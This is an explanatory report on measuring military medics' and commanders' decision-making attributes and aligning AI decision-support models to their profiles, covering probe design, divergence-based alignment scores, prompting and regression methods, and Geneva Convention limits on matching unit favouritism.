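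An apparent conflict between what decision makers say and what they do may be due to chance, so it is worth checking this before deciding which to follow. Suppose a medic says she ignores which unit a casualty belongs to, but in ten pairs of equally wounded patients she treats the one from her own unit first seven times. Someone with no preference would have about a 17 per cent chance of doing so at least seven times, so this is weak evidence against her claim. If she did so in 28 of 40 pairs, the chance of a result at least that high would be below 1 per cent.

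The researchers can then ask her why. She may recognise a habit she dislikes, in which case the model should follow her principle. She may point to something the scenarios did not control for, such as patients from her own unit being closer to her. Or she may conclude that she favours her own unit and see nothing wrong with it, in which case someone has to decide whether a model is allowed to copy her.

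Keswani and colleagues propose building this conversation into the software. The software would show people the conflict in a safe, anonymous setting, ask why they think it exists, and let them choose whether to change the model or their own decision. They acknowledge that there is little evidence about how best to do this. They also note that people may not know at first how they want to decide, and that the model that best fits someone's choices can change over time. A profile should therefore be dated and rechecked later.

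Relying on stated principles is also risky, because people can misjudge themselves or say what they think others want to hear. A commander may say she would accept heavy losses for a bridge, then refuse when she has to decide. One safeguard is to run the model on decisions she has already made and let her correct it before she relies on it. If its decisions still differ from hers, the model should only advise her.

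### How exact the match must be

People can trust colleagues whose judgement doesn't exactly match their own. According to Keswani and colleagues, Borders and colleagues (2025) found that medics were willing to delegate triage decisions to medics with a different tolerance for personal risk, as long as it was within a professionally acceptable range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own triage decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who reported favouring patients from their own group.

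Keswani and colleagues conclude that cognitive alignment may involve soft constraints, which allow some variation, and hard constraints, which rule out certain reasoning. A simple measure of similarity represents both poorly. Suppose researchers measure willingness to accept personal danger on a scale from 0 to 1. A medic scores 0.4 and would delegate to anyone between 0.2 and 0.7. Colleagues who score 0.15 and 0.65 are equally far from her score, but she would delegate only to the second.

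Averaging across attributes can hide a difference that matters to the decision maker. Suppose the alignment score is 1 minus the average difference between a model and a medic on four attributes, one of which is favouring one's own unit. Model A differs from her by 0.4 on favouritism and matches her on the other three, so it scores 0.9. Model B matches her on favouritism and differs by 0.3 on each of the others, so it scores about 0.78. If she rejects any favouritism and can tolerate the other differences, she should prefer model B despite its lower score.

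Decision makers can share a system more easily when each accepts a range of settings. If three medics accept risk settings of 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.8, all of them would accept a single model set at 0.55, even though it might not match any of them exactly.

The medics were talking about other medics, and Keswani and colleagues suggest only that people might tolerate similar variation in an AI. The finding also doesn't show what medics who favour their own group want from a colleague, or give a range for other command decisions. A commander might accept a deputy who valued the bridge at 250 casualties instead of 300, but someone would have to ask commanders to find out.

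### What a model must not match

Some attributes are easier to match than to justify. McVay and colleagues measure "affiliation focus", which is how much a person prioritises patients associated with their own military unit, and "merit focus", which closely resembles moral desert in the ambulance case. They report that aligned models matched people significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes tested. British trials in October 2025 also measured whether participants favoured people by affiliation or role, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*.

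In war, the law restricts what a medical service may do with such a profile. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids adverse distinctions among the wounded based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. It adds that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise states that any distinction among the wounded may be based only on their medical condition.

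Affiliation focus fails this test, because belonging to the medic's unit is not a medical reason. *Combat Casualty Care* describes a case in which an American soldier and an allied Iraqi soldier arrive with gunshot wounds to the chest and low oxygen levels. There is one chest tube tray and enough local anaesthetic for one patient. The other will get a needle to relieve the pressure and a flight medic to monitor him. A model matched to an American medic with a high affiliation focus would give the tube to the American. Under Article 12, the model should look for a medical difference, such as who is deteriorating faster. If there is none, it could suggest drawing lots, so that the choice doesn't depend on who either man is.

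Merit focus fails for the same reason. If a soldier caused the explosion that wounded everyone, his blame does not make his treatment less urgent. The ambulance case with the robber and the clerk falls outside the Convention, which applies to armed conflict and occupation, so the limits in that case would have to come from domestic law, medical ethics and the ambulance service's rules.

The other two attributes leave more room for individual judgement, because neither ranks patients by who they are. Personal safety is how much danger a medic accepts, and search or stay is when to look for more patients. Article 15 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the wounded without delay, so an army couldn't set its models to stop looking. But two medics can respect that duty and still disagree about when to leave a patient. The attributes can also interact.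 A medic who runs through gunfire to reach her own side's wounded but not the enemy's is showing a group preference, even if it looks like caution.

Military practice has not always followed the rule. *Saving Life, Limb, and Eyesight* reports that Coalition hospitals in Iraq and Afghanistan admitted severely injured local people only if beds were free and Coalition fire had caused the injuries. It describes the usual defence, that people have special obligations to friends, family and comrades. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* goes further, holding that mass-casualty triage rules require medical staff to return their own side's soldiers to battle before treating more critically wounded patients. *When, if ever, should military physicians violate a military order* notes that medical staff keep some discretion in practice.

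These accounts show that an army may want its models to favour its own soldiers, but they don't make that preference lawful. Article 12 makes one allowance for military needs: an army that has to abandon wounded soldiers to the enemy must leave medical staff with them "as far as military considerations permit". The sentence about the order of treatment contains no such exception. If an army believes another legal rule permits a preference, its lawyers should defend that preference openly as policy, rather than let it enter a model through one medic's profile.

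Individual medics can also face pressure from the people around them. In *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel*, a doctor recalls having 25 consultation coupons for a crowd of several hundred. A Chadian nurse insisted on taking local soldiers, while the doctor was thinking of 30 dying children. If researchers built a profile from choices made under such pressure, the model might learn the nurse's priorities along with the doctor's.

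The model also shouldn't treat a legal limit as one more preference to weigh. The second phase of the In the Moment program deals with trade-offs between conflicting attributes, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. In a trade-off, a strong enough preference can outweigh everything else, so the software should rule out forbidden reasons before weighing anything. Testers can check this by changing a patient's unit or nationality while keeping the injuries the same. If the order of treatment changes, the model is using a forbidden reason, even if its explanation mentions only the injuries.

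Measuring affiliation focus is still worthwhile, because the results can be used to warn a medic about a bias. But a medic who favours her own unit may well trust a model that does the same, so her trust doesn't justify giving her that model.

Article 12 covers the treatment of the wounded, not how many soldiers a commander should risk for a bridge. For targeting or the use of reserves, military lawyers and senior officers would have to list the forbidden considerations separately, preferably before anyone measures a commander's preferences.

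## Measuring how a person decides

Once an organisation has chosen whose judgement to match and which considerations to rule out, it has to find out how that person decides. Cohn and colleagues describe a full procedure for doing this in triage, developed through three studies in 12 months. They proposed attributes, wrote probes to bring them out, collected people's choices, scored the choices and turned the scores into profiles. A mistake at any stage carries through to the alignment score, where it is hard to spot.

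### Attributes and probes

Nobody can observe attributes directly, so researchers begin with a hypothesis about which ones matter. Hu and colleagues drew theirs from earlier research and from cognitive task analysis, a type of interview in which experts explain how they handle the hard parts of their work. Cohn and colleagues took advice from senior military medical staff and began with three attributes: willingness to deny or withdraw care, concern for a patient's later quality of life, and the priority given to the mission.

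Ten people, some medical professionals and some without medical training, worked through three written scenarios and gave a total of 28 probe responses. Experts scored the responses on each attribute. The researchers plotted the scores and saw clusters, which they interpreted as distinct styles of deciding. This is weak evidence, and the mix of participants weakens it further. A nurse and an accountant may choose differently because only the nurse knows which wounds can wait, so the clusters could partly reflect medical training.

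The list of attributes has also kept changing. A later internal test used maximisation (holding out for the best option instead of settling for a good one), orthodoxy and sacred values. The next two studies used quality of life again, along with "value of life", or how strongly a person prioritises the number of lives saved. A medic who scores high on value of life treats several moderately injured patients before one critical patient if that saves more people. The trials that McVay and colleagues report use four other attributes, including personal safety. A profile therefore covers only the tendencies its designers thought to ask about.

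Participants in Cohn's studies also took standard psychological tests of traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules. These tests could provide an independent check on the probes, since a medic who looks cautious in the probes should usually look cautious in the tests too. Cohn and colleagues say they correlated the two sets of results but give no figures for how well they agreed.

The probes present a series of events that an imaginary combat medic faces. In one of the ten probes for value of life, the participant sees two casualties on a computer screen and has to pick one of five actions under time pressure. DARPA asked for mainly forced-choice probes because a short list of options makes it easier to tell which attribute explains a choice. It also asked for "psychological fidelity", meaning that a probe should engage the same mental processes and stresses as the real decision.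 The two aims conflict somewhat, because a real medic can do things that aren't on the list, such as shouting for help or asking a lightly wounded soldier to hold a bandage.

Someone then has to assign each option a score. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe for ingroup bias in which a medic chooses whether to first treat a soldier from their own unit with substantial internal injuries or an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. Treating the soldier first scores 100, and treating the enemy first scores 10.

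A medic who treats the soldier before the enemy may do so because she considers the soldier's internal injuries more urgent, yet she would score 100 for a bias she may not have. A second probe with the injuries swapped would help. If she then treats the enemy first, she is basing her choice on the injuries.

Probes could measure a commander's priorities in much the same way. In the bridge example, the frontal attack was 20 percentage points more likely to succeed than the flanking attack but would lose more lives. Researchers could keep that 20-point difference fixed and vary the number of extra casualties. A commander who accepts 40 but refuses 60 values the bridge at between 200 and 300 casualties, and asking her about 50 would halve that range. But the answer applies only to that bridge in that operation, and she may answer differently when the soldiers are her own.

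### Turning choices into a profile

The simplest profile is an average. Adams and colleagues calculate a model's alignment score as one minus the gap between the average attribute value of its choices and the target value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model whose choices average 0.7 when the target is 0.5 scores 0.8.

Averages discard a lot of information. A medic who always takes the middle course and a medic who swings between the two extremes can both average 0.5, but they would be very different to work with.

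Cohn and colleagues therefore represent each attribute as a probability distribution, which shows how much a person's choices vary as well as where they centre. They build it by *kernel density estimation*. This method places a small, smooth hill over the score of each choice the medic made, on a line from 0 to 1, and adds the hills together. Many scores close together form a peak, while a lone unusual choice leaves a low bump. Scaling the total area under the curve to 1 makes it a probability distribution.

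The researchers adopted this method partly to save time. Their early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, and they hoped smoothing would let them use fewer. Smoothing fills the gaps between a medic's answers by assuming that she would have chosen similarly in cases she wasn't asked about.

### Comparing two profiles

To compare a person's distribution with a model's, Cohn and colleagues use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they don't overlap at all. For distributions P and Q, let M be the average of the two. The divergence is then

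D(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. To find the entropy, multiply each option's probability p by log₂ p, add up the results and reverse the sign. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0.

If a medic picks the first of two options 80 per cent of the time and a model picks it 60 per cent of the time, their entropies are 0.722 and 0.971, which average 0.846. The mixture M picks the first option 70 per cent of the time and has an entropy of 0.881, so the divergence is 0.881 − 0.846 = 0.035. If the model instead picks the first option 20 per cent of the time, both entropies are 0.722, the mixture is an even split with an entropy of 1, and the divergence is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278.

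*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) interprets the divergence as how much seeing one choice reduces your uncertainty about whether the medic or the model made it, when both are equally likely beforehand. With the 60 per cent model, the best possible guess about the source would be right 60 per cent of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. With the 20 per cent model, it would be right 80 per cent of the time.

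DARPA wanted an alignment score from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). Divergence falls as alignment rises, so the programme has to convert it. Cohn and colleagues give the score's upper bound as 1 but don't state the conversion. The obvious choice is one minus the divergence, but *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust* (2023) measures the similarity of human and AI decisions with the square root of the divergence, which gives noticeably different scores. The table shows both scores for a medic who picks the first option 80 per cent of the time. The last column shows how often the medic and the model would make the same choice if each chose at random at its own rate.

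| Model picks the first option | Divergence | 1 − divergence | 1 − square root | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.108 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 68% |
| 60% | 0.035 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 32% |

The model in the bottom row usually makes the opposite choice from the medic, yet it scores a respectable-sounding 0.72 under the simpler conversion. With the square root, it scores 0.47.

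The base of the logarithm also affects the score. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026), which also uses the divergence to measure alignment between human and AI choices, gives its maximum as log 2. That equals 1 in base 2 but about 0.69 with natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, one minus the divergence could never fall below 0.31, even for a model that never made the medic's choice. Until the programme publishes its conversion, readers can reasonably compare scores within one study but can't infer much from a score on its own.

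### Why single-number targets squeezed the scores

In a small internal test, Cohn and colleagues tried both single numbers and distributions as targets. With single numbers, alignment scores typically fell between 0.3 and 0.5, even for models whose decisions the researchers had crafted to be ideally aligned. With distributions, the scores spread out, and the team used distributions from then on.

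They don't explain the squeeze in detail, but a simple case shows how it could happen. Suppose a medic's choices fall evenly across five score levels from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. If her profile contains only that average, a comparison of distributions treats her as if she picked the middle level every time. A model that copied all her choices would pick the middle level only a fifth of the time, so its divergence from the target would be 0.61 and its score would be 0.39.

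The single number also does not distinguish good models from bad ones. A model that picked the middle level a fifth of the time and the lowest level the rest of the time would also score 0.39, because only the share of middle choices affects the score. When the target is the medic's full distribution, the perfect copy scores 1 and this model scores 0.56.

When researchers compare distributions, the result depends on how wide they make the hills. Suppose all of a medic's choices score 0.3 and all of a model's score 0.7. If the hills are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two profiles hardly overlap and one minus the divergence is 0.09. If the standard deviation is 0.2, that figure rises to 0.51, although no decision has changed. The width matters most when there are few probes, because with many probes researchers can use narrow hills and still get a smooth curve. Cohn and colleagues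 don't report the width they used.

### Matching profiles and different decisions

In the table, the model with the same profile as the medic gets a perfect score but makes the same choice as she does only 68 per cent of the time. Both pick the first option in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases and the second in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. A model that always picked the first option would agree with her 80 per cent of the time but score lower because it never varies.

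A medic who treats the patient with the better odds in eight cases out of ten presumably has reasons for the two exceptions, such as a patient who is deteriorating quickly. A model that makes its exceptions in the same two cases agrees with her in all ten, while a model that makes them in two other cases agrees with her in only six. The divergence is zero for both models because it doesn't depend on which choice was made in which case.

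DARPA's announcement defined alignment as showing the same attributes as the trusted person "in the same contexts". A score that compares only overall distributions cannot test for that. This limitation matters a great deal to a medic, who has to act on the recommendation for the patient in front of her.

The alternative is to score each case separately. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025), also part of In the Moment, gave a model 1 point for choosing the same insurance plan as its target person and 0 for any other plan. The three target people had risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. The three models tested each matched about 89 per cent of choices overall and did worst on the person with a risk tolerance of 0.5. The study applies this scoring rule well outside triage. But the target people were invented,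 and the researchers used a neural network to estimate the risk tolerance behind each plan, so the results don't show that the method captures how real people choose insurance.

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses a related rule, counting a model as correct if the option it chooses has the attribute values closest to the target. It leaves out ties, which can be a problem when scoring people with moderate attributes. If a person's target is 0.5 and a probe has two options scored 0 and 1, both options are equally close, so the probe isn't counted.

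Scoring case by case also penalises a model for the person's own inconsistency. If a medic repeats a set of probes a month later and makes the same choice on 85 per cent of them, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match the medic much more often than that. Researchers could measure this consistency by giving people some probes twice, and report it alongside the model's score.

### Calibrating probes against a population

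The scoring of options was another weak point. Cohn and colleagues concluded that fixed scores from experts can introduce bias and miss differences in how people reason, and that the quality-of-life scores needed the most improvement. After their third study, they developed a method that doesn't rely on experts to decide what each choice means.

The researchers first had a larger group of people, the calibration population, complete two sets of probes, one of simple trade-offs and one of realistic triage scenarios. For each probe, they worked out how likely people with a given level of an attribute were to make each choice. They then gave the same probes to a new person or a model and inferred the level of the attribute that best fitted the answers.

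Suppose the population contains two equally large groups, one high and one low on value of life. In one scenario, 90 per cent of the high group and 60 per cent of the low group treat two moderately wounded patients before a critical one. In another, 70 per cent of the high group and 20 per cent of the low group do so. A new medic treats the moderately wounded first in both. If her choices in the two scenarios are otherwise unrelated, the probability that she belongs to the high group is

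(0.9 × 0.7) ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.84

Most of the evidence comes from the second scenario. In the first, most people in both groups chose the same option she did, so her choice reveals little about her. An expert who scored the options in advance might have given the two choices equal weight.

According to Cohn and colleagues, the new profiles were more accurate, and alignment scores based on them predicted trust better than the old scores did. However, the team devised the method after the old scores gave weak results for quality of life, and tested it on data from the same study. Testing it on new participants would be fairer.

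The method also depends on the simple trade-offs measuring the attribute properly. Someone may readily choose to save three strangers over one when the question is abstract, but in practice stay with the one who is screaming. The people used to calibrate the probes also have to resemble the people being profiled. That is feasible for medics, since an army has thousands of them, but a division has only a handful of brigade commanders. Researchers would probably have to calibrate command probes on more junior officers and hope that they weigh losses as brigade commanders do.

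### Too few probes and unclear scenarios

Cohn and colleagues ran their second study with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They used about 12 probes per attribute, but concluded that this was too few for a detailed profile.

With few probes, chance alone can make a person look much less decided than she is. If a medic would treat the patient with the better odds in 80 per cent of all possible cases, there is a 21 per cent chance that she will do so in no more than two thirds of 12 probes. With 40 probes the chance falls to about 2 per cent. In their third study the researchers cut each scenario to six probes, which raises the chance to 34 per cent. They also tried a new way of building distributions from small samples, but no method can recover choices that a person never made.

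At 40 probes for each of four attributes, a medic would have to make 160 choices, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at a minute each. The number of questions is within DARPA's limit of hundreds for a whole domain, but the session would be harder to fit into a unit's preparations for deployment, or into work in the field, where DARPA hoped service members might one day use the probes to tune their own systems. Software could shorten the session by choosing each probe according to the previous answers, as in the search for the value of the bridge.

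Participants in the second study also often couldn't understand a scenario well enough to apply their usual strategy with confidence. If a medic can't tell which of two patients is more likely to survive, her choice may be a guess that doesn't reflect how much she cares about survival. The team had been trying to make the scenarios immersive, but decided instead to make the important facts stand out. In the third study, they added a standard injury-severity score for each patient, based on visible vital signs.

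Cohn and colleagues say these scores made the trade-offs clearer without constraining people's judgement. That may be right, but a number beside each patient also draws attention to the odds of survival, and could nudge participants toward the choices that count as high on value of life. A medic under fire has no such number, so a profile built from the clearer probes may better describe how she weighs known odds than how she acts when she has to estimate them.

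### Whether attributes are stable

Measuring how a person decides assumes that people have stable attributes to measure. Cohn and colleagues adopt this as a principle, so they count a medic as consistent even when the medic turns to critical patients once enough others are safe.

The principle is reasonable but difficult to test. If researchers can attribute any change to the situation, no set of choices can count as evidence against stability. DARPA was more cautious, warning in its announcement that attributes "may change across scenarios".

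A direct test of whether profiles are stable would be to give the same people equivalent probes several weeks apart, once when rested and once after a night shift. If a medic's two profiles differ about as much as the profiles of two different medics, then each profile mostly reflects her state on the day she answered the probes. Cohn and colleagues list the study of profiles over time as future work.

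### Checking probes against behaviour

Even a stable profile would be of little use if people's answers to probes didn't match their behavior. McVay and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether people's answers to the attribute probes predicted what they did in "open world" triage, where participants act in a simulated scene instead of picking from a short list.

Their slides say that the answers predicted behaviour, and list five kinds of effect. These concern the order in which participants treated casualties, their decisions about evacuation, the tags they put on casualties to show priority, proximity, and the sudden introduction of a threat.

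This is some of the most useful evidence in the programme because it relates answers on multiple-choice questions to what medics actually do. Its strength is hard to judge, though, because the slides don't include effect sizes or identify which attribute predicted which behaviour. The patients' injuries probably determine most of what a competent medic does. An attribute could then have a statistically detectable effect on the order of treatment while changing only one decision in fifty, and matching it would hardly be worth the effort. A convincing report would include how much better the researchers could predict a medic's actions from the injuries and her profile together than from the injuries alone.

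*Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* describes First VResponder, a simulator that presents a standard mass-casualty scene and records each participant's triage and treatment. Its registry holds data from nearly 700 people, including paramedics, nurses and military medics. If future users answered attribute probes before entering the simulator, researchers could compare those answers with the users' decisions in the simulator on a much larger scale.

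Even in virtual reality, a participant who runs through simulated gunfire is in no danger, which matters most for the personal safety attribute. For commanders, the nearest equivalent to virtual reality is a wargame or a field exercise, but each one takes days and yields only a few major decisions per commander. Comparing probes with behaviour should be easier in cybersecurity, where Kitware is now applying the method, because networks log what their defenders do.

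### Recording how people reach a choice

Cohn and colleagues divide a decision into three phases: understanding the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out. Their triage probes focus on forming a plan. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Cohn's paper, cites earlier research in which experts differed in all three phases: how they engaged with information, what they chose and when they acted on it. A probe that presents every fact on one screen and asks for an immediate answer will miss much of this variation.

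The same choices can also result from different ways of deciding. Keswani and colleagues point out that many researchers model people as adding up weighted considerations, but that people in interviews often described using rules with thresholds.

Two people can respond identically to a set of probes while following different rules. Suppose one medic runs to a casualty under fire if the run improves the casualty's chance of survival by more than her own risk of being killed, while another never goes if his risk is above 10 per cent. Researchers give them three probes in which the casualty would gain 10 percentage points and the medic's risk is 2, 5 or 20 per cent. Both medics go in the first two cases and stay in the third, so their profiles are identical. But if a casualty would gain 60 points at a risk of 20 per cent, the first medic goes and the second stays. A model that had learned the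 wrong rule for one of them would give that medic advice he or she would find alarming.

More varied probes would distinguish these two medics, but *process tracing*, or recording the information a person consults before deciding, could do it sooner. The software would hide each fact behind a button and log which facts the medic opened, in what order and for how long. If the second medic checked the danger first and stopped when he saw 20 per cent, without looking at the casualty's condition, he would probably be using a threshold. The log would also show how much information people want before they decide, which a forced choice doesn't measure.

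However, a medic may open every panel out of habit and base the decision on only one, and hiding facts behind buttons may change how people search for them. Interviewing medics about a few of their choices would help researchers interpret the logs. A commander gets much of her information by questioning her staff, so researchers would need to record what she asked during an exercise, whom she asked and when she stopped.

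## Building a model that follows a person's profile

The easiest way to make a model follow a person's profile is to describe the person's tendencies to a language model. Builders can also have the model score the options and use a formula to choose among them, or train software on many labelled decisions.

### Describing the attribute in a prompt

Hu and colleagues introduced the first method for triage in 2024. The model starts with a system message, a set of standing instructions that defines one attribute and describes how someone high or low on it behaves. For high continuing care, the instruction would be to keep treating current patients instead of switching to new ones. The model then reads the scenario, writes out its reasoning and picks an option. Switching to a different user only requires changing the message, not retraining the model.

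A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so Hu and colleagues ran it repeatedly and counted the answers as votes. To steer it toward high fairness, they ran it five times with a high-fairness message and five times with a low-fairness one. An option gained a vote each time the model chose it under the high-fairness message and lost one each time the model chose it under the low-fairness message.

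The subtraction corrects for a model's tendency to choose one option whatever the message. Suppose a model tends to treat patient A. It picks A three times and B twice with the high-fairness message, and A all five times with the low-fairness one. A ends up with 3 − 5 = −2 votes and B with 2 − 0 = 2. The method picks B because the high-fairness message made B more likely, even though most of the high-fairness runs chose A.

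The test used 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. Llama 2 13B did best of the four models. Without steering, it picked the high option about half the time. With the message alone, it chose correctly in 79.6 per cent of runs when the target was high and 76.1 per cent when it was low. Adding weighted voting raised these figures to 83.0 and 86.4 per cent. The method failed on Falcon 7B, whose accuracy on high targets fell from 60.6 per cent without steering to 46.5 per cent with the full method.

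*ALIGN*, the 2025 successor, tested newer models on the same scenarios without voting. Average accuracy was 75.0 per cent for Mistral 7B, 65.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 75.3 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 74.1 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama 3.3 did no better than Mistral despite being ten times its size. Kaleido-XXL, which was built to judge how values bear on a situation, reached 82.6. Almost all the unsteered models scored exactly 50, because a model that ignores the target picks the same option for both targets, which is right for one and wrong for the other.

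These tests are small and fairly easy. Only three scenarios measure protocol focus, so one more mistake lowers that score by 17 points. The people who wrote the scenarios also labelled the options, and meant the labels to be obvious. The results show that a model can usually follow a plain description of an attribute, but not that it can match a particular medic.

The method did worse on opinion surveys, where *ALIGN* describes people by region, education or income. Steering raised Mistral's average accuracy from 47.6 to 54.4 per cent but barely changed Llama 70B's. For people earning $100,000 or more, it lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 70.0 to 56.4 per cent. A commander's rank and branch would probably be a similarly poor substitute for measuring how she decides.

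### Moderate profiles and exact priorities

A moderate person is much harder to describe in words than an extreme one. In the health insurance study by Mainali and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were nearly perfect for the very cautious and very risk-tolerant targets. Overall accuracy was about 89 per cent, which implies roughly 70 per cent for the moderate target. Mainali and colleagues point out that descriptions of moderate risk tolerance tend to use wording from the extremes. The voting may also have lowered accuracy for the moderate target, because votes from both extreme prompts counted against the moderate person's options, even where a moderate and a cautious person would want the same plan.

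A profile can describe a person's preferences more precisely with numbers than with adjectives. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send a patient to the emergency department unnecessarily. If that ratio is r and the probability of an emergency is p, sending the patient is better when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + r). The model should therefore send anyone whose chance of an emergency is above about 17 per cent when the ratio is 5, or above 50 per cent when it is 1.

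The researchers used 1,248 variants of cases written by physicians. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another, then inferred the ratio that best explained its recommendations. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning, and so did the DeepSeek models when they reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the ratio. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its recommendations in the right direction, but too little, especially at extreme ratios such as 0.1 and 100.

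A muted response like Claude's would be easy to overlook in practice. Two medics with very different priorities would each see the advice change when they entered their own ratio, but the advice they got would be more similar than it should be.

When no ratio was stated, the models' implied priorities favoured safety moderately to strongly, and changed with the amount of reasoning. An unsteered baseline model therefore has default priorities that nobody chose.

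The cases were civilian and the researchers set the ratios themselves, so the study doesn't show that a model can match a real person. The same kind of instruction would suit some command decisions, though. For example, a commander could state how much worse it is to hold back the reserve when a flank needs it than to send it needlessly. Someone would still have to measure her ratio and check that the model follows it.

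### Scoring the options and picking the nearest

In 2025, Kitware's researchers introduced *few-shot comparative regression*, a method in which the language model scores the options and a formula picks one. In their earlier work, the model made the choice itself.

For each attribute in the profile, the software gives the model a definition, a scoring scale and five example scenarios with known scores. It picks examples that resemble the new case and cover the full range of scores. The model compares all the options, writes a short reason for each and gives each a score. The software then picks the option whose scores are closest to the person's profile.

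Adams and colleagues illustrate this with a medic's choice between treating their own soldier first and treating an enemy first. The target for ingroup bias is 90 out of 100. The model scores treating the soldier first at 100 and treating the enemy first at 0, so the software picks the soldier, whose score is 10 points from the target rather than 90.

With several attributes, the software uses straight-line distance. Suppose the target is 0.8 on value of life and 0.2 on quality of life. Option A scores 0.7 and 0.6, and option B scores 0.4 and 0.2. Their distances from the target are

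A: √((0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.2 − 0.6)²) = √0.17 ≈ 0.41

B: √((0.8 − 0.4)² + (0.2 − 0.2)²) = √0.16 = 0.40

The software recommends B by a margin of about 0.01. If the model had scored A at 0.58 on quality of life instead of 0.6, A's distance would have been 0.39 and the recommendation would have changed. Averaging several runs, as *Steerable Pluralism* does, reduces random errors of this size but not consistent ones. When two options are this close, the medic should see both.

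The formula also weights both attributes equally, although the medic may not. If the gap on quality of life counted double, A's distance would rise to 0.57 and the model would choose B by a wide margin. If the gap on value of life counted double, the model would choose A, with a distance of 0.42 against B's 0.57. The profile records where the medic stands on each attribute but not how much a mismatch on each would bother her. Kitware has since added a prediction of how relevant each attribute is to a scenario. This should help when an attribute has little bearing on the case, but it doesn't show which mismatch she would mind more.

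On the triage scenarios, Adams and colleagues report an average alignment score 31 per cent higher than the baseline's and improvements on most targets. *Steerable Pluralism* tests the method outside triage on two public datasets. One contains moral questions from Reddit with chatbot answers, labelled for values such as care and loyalty. The other contains pairs of chatbot answers, rated for qualities such as helpfulness and length.

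With Llama 3.3 70B, the method picked the right answer to the moral questions 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for a prompt describing the target. On the rated answers, the method scored 68.4 per cent and the prompt 57.2. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the rated answers, so both still made many errors. These tests often set targets for several attributes at once, which is harder than following one. A smaller prompted model did no better than guessing when it had to match all five qualities of the rated answers.

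The options' scores don't depend on the user, so when command changes hands, the software can reuse the stored scores and compare them with the new commander's profile. With six attributes at seven levels each, the same scores can be used with any of 7⁶ = 117,649 possible profiles.

The software gives advice more slowly because it needs a separate long prompt for each attribute. It also needs labelled examples. The two public datasets supplied 296 and 500 training scenarios, and an army would have to persuade experienced officers to label similar scenarios for command.

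### Aligned models against baseline models

The programme's evaluators compared aligned models with baseline models on the four attributes used in their triage trials. Besides the results for each attribute alone, McVay and colleagues report that aligned models did significantly better on several invented two-attribute combinations and on four-attribute profiles taken from real participants. The advantage held across different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

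The four-attribute result is the most useful, because real people have several attributes at once. But the baseline is easy to beat, since it has no information about the target. A model set to the average medic would be a harder comparison.

McVay and colleagues also report that the gap between aligned and baseline models was larger than the variation in people's own scores. This may weaken the case for personal profiles. Suppose medics score between 0.4 and 0.6 on personal safety, and the baseline model behaves like someone at 0.9. A model matched to each medic would be much closer to that medic than the baseline is, but so would a single model set to 0.5, which would never be more than 0.1 away. Most of the improvement would then come from making the model behave like medics in general. Personal profiles would be worth the effort mainly for attributes on which medics differ widely.

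### Laying out the decision as a table

A model may also misjudge a case because it overlooks a fact or gives it the wrong weight. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the decision into four steps to make such mistakes easier to find. The model first lists the options and the facts relevant to each. It then weights the facts according to the target attribute and drops any weighted below a cut-off (0.3 for triage). Next, it combines the remaining facts into a formula. Finally, it picks the option with the highest total and explains the choice.

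In the example of the robber in the ambulance and the clerk in the store, a target of high continuing care might give treatment status a weight of 0.9, severity 0.4 and blame 0.1. The model leaves blame out of the scores because its weight is below the cut-off. If both men's injuries rate 0.8 for severity and only the robber is already being treated, the robber scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.22 and the clerk scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the model recommends driving on with the robber.

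Chen and colleagues corrected the original 62 triage scenarios and expanded them to 200. The table compares some of their results with those of Hu and colleagues, as percentages of correct choices.

| Method | Model | Scenarios | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone (Hu and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | 62 | 73.0 | 64.2 |
| Prompt with weighted voting (Hu and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | 62 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
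| Prompt with majority voting (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 200 | 89.0 | 49.5 |
| *DecisionFlow* (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 200 | 90.5 | 68.0 |

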